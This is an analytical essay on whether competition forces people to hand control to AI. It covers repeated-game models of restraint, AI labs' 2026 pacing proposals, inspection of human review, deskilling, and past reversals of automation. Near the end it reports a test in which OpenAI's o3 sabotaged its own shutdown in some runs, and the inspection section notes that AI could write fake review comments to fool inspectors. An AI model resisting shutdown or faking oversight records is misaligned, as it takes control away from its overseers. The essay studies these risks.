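Competition can also shape what people want, so the choices they make in private life may partly result from competition between AI companies. This weakens the evidence from private life. Someone asking for romantic advice has no business rival, but the companies offering it compete for users. If users prefer an assistant that makes their decisions for them, a company that trains its assistant to hold back may lose them to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* found that even a scoring model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score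 to the answer more likely to disempower the user.

Taken too far, this objection makes the argument impossible to test, because every preference has causes and a defender could count any of them as competition. A more useful test is whether people regret delegating. Some users in the study sent messages that the AI had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". They had chosen to delegate without pressure from a rival, and they wished they hadn't. Better information or a more restrained assistant might have helped them, but a treaty between rivals would not have.

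### Which cases look compelled

Competition most clearly forces delegation when delay means immediate defeat, as it does for the ship's crew facing eight missiles or the trading firms that race within millionths of a second. Ukraine also seems to have been forced to use drones that finish an attack alone, in response to enemy jamming. Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 is a weaker case. The company defended the change partly by pointing to what competitors might do, but it was judging its own motives.

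The delegation in Robodebt and the romantic messages looks chosen, though AI suppliers compete to please their users. The programmers' waning attention looks more like fatigue than choice or compulsion.

In the most important commercial cases, delegation is still partly forced and partly chosen. A frontier developer that lets agents review code gains speed over its rivals, but it would want that speed even without rivals. Executives who cut jobs early and firms that stop reviewing software have similarly mixed motives. Their public explanations will not settle which motive is stronger. Offering them an enforceable common rule would reveal more, because the reluctant owner of Birch would accept it and the owner who dislikes approvers would not.

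Both kinds of owner can also compete in the same market. If Alder's owner is glad to be rid of human approvers and Birch's owner wishes she could have kept hers, his free choice forces her to go without them. A rule that let her bring them back would have to bind him too, and he won't want to agree to it unless she compensates him.

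## Whether rivals can agree to keep human control

Rivals can restrain themselves without a formal agreement. Birch's owner may keep her approver because she expects Alder's owner to keep his, and knows that if she dropped hers, he would soon do the same. If arrangements like this can last, the third premise of the competitive-displacement argument, that rivals cannot coordinate, is false.

### How repeated dealing sustains restraint

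Economists use repeated games to study whether such agreements can last. Suppose n equal firms share a total profit of 1 each period, so each earns 1/n while they all keep human control. A firm that gives up human control takes the whole market for one period. The others then give it up too, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero from then on.

Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's money, so a δ of 0.9 means that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping control is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n and so on, which adds up to (1/n)/(1 − δ). Dropping it is worth 1. The firms can hold together if

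δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A period is the time between one firm cheating and the others responding. The last column of the table shows how long a period can be with the agreement still holding, if firms value a dollar next year at 90 cents.

| Equal rivals | Weight needed on the next period | Longest time cheating can go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.1 years |
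| 10 | 0.9 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.5 days |

The freight brokers gain less from cheating than these firms do, but they also lose less afterwards. In their dilemma, a broker that drops review gains $5 a quote until the other responds, then loses $1 a quote. Keeping review therefore requires a weight of at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If each broker would notice a change within a week, almost any broker that expects to be in business next year is patient enough.

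Alder also cannot profit from cheating in secret. Most of the gain comes from answering shippers faster, which Birch would soon hear about. If Alder dropped its approver but kept the ten-minute wait to hide it, it would save $4 in staff time and lose $5 to errors. A laboratory, by contrast, uses the extra speed internally, so rivals may see nothing until its next model appears.

The formula leaves out several things that make restraint harder. Firms rarely have equal market shares, and a firm with share s needs a weight of at least 1 − s. A firm with a 5 percent share needs 0.95, even if the leader needs only 0.5. A newcomer has no share to lose, so no amount of patience will make it hold back.

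The contest may also end. Suppose each developer sees a 30 percent chance every year that some outsider wins permanently and leaves the rest with nothing. A weight of 0.9 then falls to 0.63, which is enough to sustain an agreement between two rivals but not among three. If dropping human control could itself win the contest outright, rivals could not retaliate afterwards, and the formula would give no reason to expect an agreement to hold.

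Retaliation is also an awkward threat here, because everyone would give up the human control they wanted to protect. Milder penalties, such as losing customers or staff, would be better if they were severe enough to deter cheating. Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because firms that expect one another to cheat will all cheat, however patient they are.

### How many rivals there are

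In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, also build large models. All five attended a White House meeting on AI safety in September, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and are some months behind. There are three, five or about ten frontier rivals, depending on which companies one counts, and the formula gives a required weight of 0.67, 0.8 or 0.9 respectively.

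There are few enough leading AI developers for restraint to be possible. But they are unequal, they keep their work secret, and some of them talk as if the contest will have a single winner. Among states, only the United States and China are leading contenders, which makes agreement easier, although each may fear that the other could win permanently.

Far more organisations deploy AI than build it. A thousand brokers could not sustain an unspoken agreement to keep humans in control, because they would have to notice and respond to cheating within days. So for AI use in ordinary business, the small number of developers seems to be the wrong number to consider.

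The number of AI developers may still matter, because developers decide what their products allow. When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, many customers stopped approving actions without having chosen to stop. A handful of suppliers could agree that their agents will always ask a person before moving money or deleting a live database. But a customer who dislikes being asked could switch to an open-weight model and remove the requirement. The number of developers therefore matters most for control inside the laboratories, and it matters for control in the rest of the economy only as long as restricted models are much better than unrestricted ones.

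### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

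Anthropic's reasoning is close to the competitive-displacement argument. It describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so the company was acting before any careless rival had beaten it.

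Competition was only one of its reasons. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate. Its last reason would apply even to a company with no rivals. According to a RAND report it cited, the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

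The post also describes a partial success. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 with what it considered a reasonable burden, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Rivals copied the restraint that placed little burden on them, whereas the commitment Anthropic withdrew was the one that might have required it to stop.

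An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to.
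- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, in which a firm is careful as long as the others are. But Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is level with it, which is the case the displacement argument is about. The required evidence may also be hard to get. When OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record score within about a week in November, neither could have had clear evidence of a lasting lead.

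A critic can say that a promise that lapses when rivals are careless gives no protection when people need it most. Anthropic's best defence is that it could have kept the old wording and made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent. An honest retreat is more useful to others than a promise the company would have broken, but it still means that one of the companies most willing to make sacrifices for safety has backed away from a commitment.

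The policy is about pausing development, which is related to keeping human control but slows a laboratory much more. Pausing stops the work, whereas having people review the riskiest steps slows it a little. In the same document, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to look for problems in the logs, whatever its rivals do. The withdrawn promise is therefore good evidence that a company will not commit to pausing unless its rivals do too, but weaker evidence that it will not keep human review on its own.

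### What the laboratories proposed in autumn 2026

By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was calling for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). Amodei published an essay that month calling for a slower pace. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

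In late November Pachocki made a more specific proposal. Developers would adopt common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and would not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. It reflects pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

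Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Small sacrifices like this make coordination easier, because a rival that knows where others stand has less reason to assume the worst.

The scores also suggest that time may be short. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A limit that would have taken two years to reach at the old rate would take less than four months at the new one.

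On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked every frontier laboratory to accept shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, to preserve humanity's control over its own future (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards, and that the first should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that the rules had to apply to every laboratory so that cautious ones would not fall behind, and said that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

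Amodei (2026) made his own offer the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

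Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap between that and 14 days roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone, although Amodei also calls the shorter wait an experiment that could grow. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading is poor evidence.

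Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. This is a strong objection to the wait as a safeguard, but the wait may be worth more as a first move that rivals can see and copy.

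Amodei believes such moves do spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that the opposite race is also real. This is his account of his own company, but competition for scarce researchers is a plausible reason for a firm to be careful even when its customers don't care.

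Governments have also intervened. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. These events show that the state can hold back every American developer at once, but not that it would use this power to keep people in control, since officials have published little about what they test for.

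### Measuring the limit

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's scores too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures but argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

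Evidence from open-weight models supports the worry that perplexity misses some progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that models with the same perplexity still improved over time at about half the rate of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those laboratories, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements it didn't cover.

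Developers could game a limit on pre-training perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would score as weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good alongside better measures.

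An alternative is to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. This requires a definition of that work, and companies would have a reason to relabel their work to avoid the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather make the definition too broad than too narrow. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but that would also restrict its safety research.

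All these disputes are about measuring what models can do, and none of the measures shows whether people are in charge of them. A company could stay below every capability limit while letting its AI agents choose the research agenda.

### What an inspector could check

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and a large data centre can be identified by its size and electricity demand, but human control has no such outward sign. Two laboratories may have the same buildings, chips and staff even if people in one read the agents' plans and people in the other click "approve" without reading them. A signature on a form does not reveal the difference, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed.

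An inspector inside the company could check which actions the software blocks until a person approves them, how long reviewers take, and how often they refuse. She could plant clearly bad requests and count how many get through, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, who refused fewer than one in seven. She could also ask the company to halt a system and see whether it can.

An inspector would need to check only a small sample of decisions. If 5 percent of the decisions that should have had a real review did not get one, a random sample of 60 such decisions would include at least one of those failures about 95 percent of the time. It is harder to make sure that the records are complete and genuine. A company could leave its most sensitive project out of the logs, or have an AI write convincing review comments. Inspectors would also see trade secrets, which is a reason to use an independent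 body rather than a rival's staff.

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have access like that of employees, making it harder for a company to hide a project it hasn't disclosed. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he says the White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. This is the most promising development for coordination because it would shorten the time that cheating could go unnoticed. But so far it depends on each company's consent.

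The problem is much worse between armies. The same drone may wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in a moment. An inspector who saw the right setting one day would not know whether it had changed by the next, and neither side would let the other's inspectors into its command systems anyway. The Pentagon's January memorandum shows how readily a government will choose speed when it cannot see what its rival is doing.

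### A treaty that held and one that failed

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly, and industry had substitutes. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned chemical, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

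The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that seemed to do ordinary medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its scientists defected in 1989.

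Cheating on human control would be harder to detect than the CFC factories were, and closer to the Soviet programme, because it puts nothing into the air and uses the same equipment as honest work. But AI companies in open societies leak more than Soviet institutes did, because their researchers change employers often and can speak to journalists, and courts can order the companies to hand over documents. An agreement among American laboratories therefore has a better chance of working than one between Washington and Beijing. The closest those two governments have come to verification so far is the hotline for reporting AI incidents that they set up in September.

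### Where law can replace agreement

A law can work even if rivals do not trust one another. Alder gains $5 a quote by dropping review while Birch keeps it. If inspectors check one quote in 1,000, a fine of more than $5,000 for each unreviewed quote removes the gain. If they check one in 100, a fine of just over $500 is enough. Neither broker has to watch the other, so the law works the same way with two brokers or 2,000. Law is therefore best suited to the deployers, who are too numerous for tacit restraint. It also applies to foreign firms that want to sell in the country.

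Existing laws on frontier AI do less than this. California, New York and the European Union now require or expect developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape these rules. A published framework makes a company's promises easier to check, but does not require a person to approve anything an AI does. The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, by requiring that people be able to oversee the system and override it.

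*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, although Open Magazine says the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. A statute would also protect the companies from a legal risk, because rivals who agree to delay products or keep up costs can look like a cartel, and competition authorities may object even if the purpose is safety.

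A country's laws cannot bind a foreign laboratory that does not need that country's market. That may be tolerable for civilian uses, as it was for the English mills, whose foreign competitors worked longer hours. At the frontier, the United States can slow down only as much as its lead over Chinese developers allows. If American law made each new model wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next, and Chinese developers did not slow down, they could gain two or three months with every generation. A lead of some months would last only a few generations, so the United States would have to use that time to reach an agreement with China or to develop safeguards that cause less delay.

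## Whether control can be taken back

Rivals who fail to agree beforehand could still take control back later, unless the fourth premise, irreversibility, is true and by then doing so would harm them more than they could bear.

### Expensive reversals and impossible ones

Suppose Alder, the broker that sends quotes without approval, wants to bring back an approver after five years. Hiring and training one might take three months and cost $50,000, which a healthy firm can afford. Alder would also earn $5 less per quote until Birch hired an approver too, but that is a coordination problem. The loss of control would be irreversible only if the brokers failed even when they all tried at once, for instance because nobody left in the trade could recognise a bad quote.

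Delegation can also be temporary. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, normally lets Boeing issue the certificates confirming that new aircraft are safe to fly. According to the FAA (2026), it took this job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. Although the FAA had delegated to a company and not a machine, the case shows that taking back control requires legal authority and people who can do the work, both of which the FAA still had.

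Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent disempowerment into three steps, in which people transfer important authority to AI, gradually lose real influence, and then lose any realistic way of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. There is plenty of evidence for the transfer of authority, so the premise depends on whether anything makes the last step likely.

### Losing the skill to judge

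People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to tell whether a machine is doing it well. The best-known measurement of this is a Polish study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres began using an AI system that points out possible growths, but only in some examinations.

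Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before they began using AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Other things changed too, including the patients, who differed somewhat before and after. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits changed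 instead. His view is supported by the fact that the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and a careless habit is easier to correct than a lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors also did not lose skill on average, though some did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI, but their trial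 was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured clinicians' skills after exposure to AI, which was the Polish study.

In randomised experiments outside medicine, people who lost AI assistance did worse, as soon as it was removed, than people who had never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant while they practised fractions, then took it away without warning. In the larger of two fraction experiments, those who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked alone. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.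 People chose how to use the assistant, so part of the gap between these two groups may reflect differences that existed beforehand.

Likewise, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Sessions in the fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. The experiments are good evidence that AI help can weaken effort and practice, but they cannot show that people would fail to recover.

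### How approving wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can read them. Because most requests for approval are routine, the person starts approving them out of habit. She also does less of the underlying work, so she understands it less and is less prepared for the rare case that matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

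Mitchell and her co-authors add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, and developers count her approval as success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that give her even less reason to look closely.

Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Fatigue is well supported. For example, paid testers at Anthropic refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

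The paper also proposes remedies, such as planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them, rotating staff, enforcing breaks and having people regularly work without AI. Regular work without AI might lower performance only slightly. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't. If doctors did one examination in ten without AI, the average would fall only to 43.9 percent. Nobody knows whether one in ten would be enough to preserve their skills, and a firm under strong competitive pressure may skip the practice. But fatigue and loss of skill look more like problems that people can choose to limit, at some sacrifice, than like a point after which control can't be taken back.

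### Losing staff and records

An organisation can lose knowledge even if each employee keeps their skills. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Government auditors reported in 2009 that relearning the process had cost $69 million, but the government did recover the ability.

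Control gets harder to take back as the people who could teach the work retire. Suppose radiologists work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and training a new one takes five years. If hospitals stop training them, half will be left after 20 years. After 35 years, no one still working will have time to train a successor before retiring. Hospitals would then have to rely on retired radiologists, textbooks or the AI itself. An AI that reads scans well might also teach the skill well, which would make recovery much easier if people had an independent way to check what it taught.

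Two models suggest how whole societies could pass a similar point of no return, though neither shows that one exists. According to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), very accurate AI agents discourage people from learning for themselves, which can push the shared knowledge that depends on this learning to a tipping point. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulates governments that keep spending on visible crises and neglect their own expertise. After 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards, recovery is no longer feasible. These time spans depend on the simulation's assumptions and have not been tested against data from real governments.

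### Systems that are hard to switch off

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organisations abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms that other procedures depended on. In Arkansas, a court struck down an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Officials then had to rush to build a replacement process, which included training human assessors.

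A sudden loss of computers is a harsher test. In March 2019 ransomware locked the systems of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand while it restored its systems, at an estimated cost of $60 million to $70 million. This was possible because its workers still knew how the plants ran. No comparable test exists for an economy in which most firms depend on AI and would have to switch it off together.

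### Political power and resistance by AI

People who profit from a system may block attempts to remove it. Johnson and colleagues report that American police unions lobbied against bans on facial recognition. They also report that the predictive policing company PredPol lost its contract with the Los Angeles police, changed its name a month later and kept selling its product elsewhere. Such resistance can cause long delays but does not always last. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer around 1950, and American tobacco companies fought regulation for decades before agreeing in 1998 to pay 46 states more than $200 billion. Tobacco companies depended on customers and workers who could vote, but owners of a fully automated economy might depend on such people much less. There is no direct evidence about that situation.

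An AI system might also resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as possible under some conditions. Staying on may help a system reach its objective, but it does not follow that every capable system will resist. In a 2025 laboratory test, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, asked OpenAI's model o3 to solve maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown anyway, possibly only because it had learned in training to finish its tasks. No AI system is publicly known to have permanently kept its owners from switching it off, so the case for this mechanism rests on such tests and on predictions about more capable systems.

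### The RAND model of a final state

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) aims to measure how close a society is to the point of no return, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter by agreeing. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

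Suppose the freight company Cedar has a board of five people that decides by majority. Any three directors can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. An observer has to look at who belongs to the coalitions to see this change, because their number and size stay the same.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose influence. Organisations may remove people from decisions or give AI systems a share in them. AI systems may also choose which options people see, as Cedar's system did when it drew up the shortlist of strategies. In the end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

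This definition describes concentrated power and would also fit three generals ruling a country. Such power is not necessarily permanent. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be: the AI systems would have to decide to return power, people might lack the skill to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The model does not measure any of these. An AI system that deferred to people would return power on request. A formal monopoly on decisions can also fail when outsiders stop obeying, as happened to Charles I and Louis XVI.

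The model is more useful for the period before the end state. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the relevant expertise and institutional knowledge.

### When people have taken control back

People have interrupted or reversed automation many times. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Trigger | Who acted | Time taken | What people got back |
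|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, October 1987 | American shares fell 22.6 percent in a day | Exchanges, with SEC approval | A year | A stop button for the whole market |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Shares plunged and largely recovered within minutes | Exchanges, with SEC approval | Five weeks | Automatic pauses in individual shares |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2020 | Two crashes killed 346 people | Aviation regulators | Grounded within 3 days of the second crash, back after 20 months | Pilots' authority over the software |
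| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Legal challenges to unlawful debts | The government, facing a court case | More than four years | Decisions based on evidence |
| Cruise taxis, October 2023 | A taxi dragged a pedestrian | California's motor vehicle department | Three weeks | A stop button, and briefly human drivers |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025 | Staff disputed the claim that a voice bot had reduced calls | The bank, under union pressure | About a month | 45 jobs answering customers |

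People regained the least control in the financial cases. After the crashes of 1987 and 2010, nobody restored human approval of each trade, and trading pauses became automatic. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall in prices before people could have understood what was happening. Such a pause is still valuable, as Knight Capital found when it lost $460 million without one.

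On the 737 MAX, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. After the redesign, the software compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter. The redesign therefore gave pilots back the decision about whether to keep the nose up, without removing the software.

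Robodebt was reversed the most fully, and its reversal took the longest. In November 2019 the government stopped claiming debts based only on the computer's averages, and conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. It later announced refunds. The agency could go back to checking people's real earnings because it still had staff and employers still had payslips.

Commonwealth Bank is a clear recent example of a firm reversing itself without a disaster. In July 2025 the bank said it no longer needed 45 jobs because its AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union replied that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The bank also kept the bot, so people kept part of the work but did not gain control of the system.

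Johnson and colleagues collected a wider set of 40 algorithms, and organisations dropped 24 of them in at least one place. They dropped consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. The cases suggest that publicity speeds up a reversal a great deal. Oregon had piloted a tool for screening child welfare cases for four years, but stopped using it two weeks after a news agency's story. Lawsuits took years, and one in Idaho required 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

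Control is also easier to take back when human judgements already exist. In August 2020 British students protested against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. The government gave way four days after the A-level results, and exam boards instead issued grades based on teachers' assessments, which they already had. Stopping a system does not necessarily undo its decisions, though, as most organisations that abandoned an algorithm never reconsidered the decisions it had already made.

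### What a slow handover would take away

In the successful cases, the harm was visible, at least to the people it hurt, and they could identify the company or agency responsible. Someone had the power to make it change, usually a regulator or a court, though at the Commonwealth Bank it was a union, and people could still do the work.

A slow and widespread handover would weaken all of these conditions. Harm would be hard to see if thousands of organisations each made slightly worse decisions, or made good decisions that served aims nobody had chosen. No single firm would be the culprit, since each could correctly say that its delegation was small and sensible. A regulator could suspend Cruise because buses, human drivers and Waymo's taxis were still available. It could not as easily suspend the AI systems that every bank uses, and it might rely on the same systems to judge whether they were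 safe.

The ability to do the work would probably last longest, because experienced people remain for decades. But it is also the hardest condition to restore, and it starts to decline as soon as firms stop training beginners. If a visible disaster happened in the first few years, many people would be ready to take over, but after 35 years there might not be many left. Early and frequent small failures could therefore protect human control more than a long period in which AI worked well.

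Past reversals are a biased sample. Researchers find cases because somebody complained, and Johnson and colleagues chose theirs partly for having enough public documentation. Their figure of 24 out of 40 is therefore not the success rate for attempts to take back control, and it leaves out cases in which nobody noticed a loss. All six cases in the table also happened in countries where humans still controlled most other institutions, so journalists, judges and engineers could correct one system from outside it. The strong version of the argument is about what happens when AI runs those institutions too, and no historical case tests that.

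A lasting delegation is evidence that control cannot be taken back only if people have tried to take it back, or at least wanted to, and found that they could not. Building owners replaced lift operators with buttons and have not brought them back, but that is because passengers do not want operators.

Organisations can test whether they could take back control without waiting for a disaster. A hospital's doctors could work without AI for one day every three months, and a bank's staff could decide a random sample of loans from the original documents. The results would show how much slower and worse people had become at the work, and whether the gap was growing. If an organisation kept failing these drills even after hiring and retraining staff, that would be much stronger evidence for the fourth premise than anything available now.
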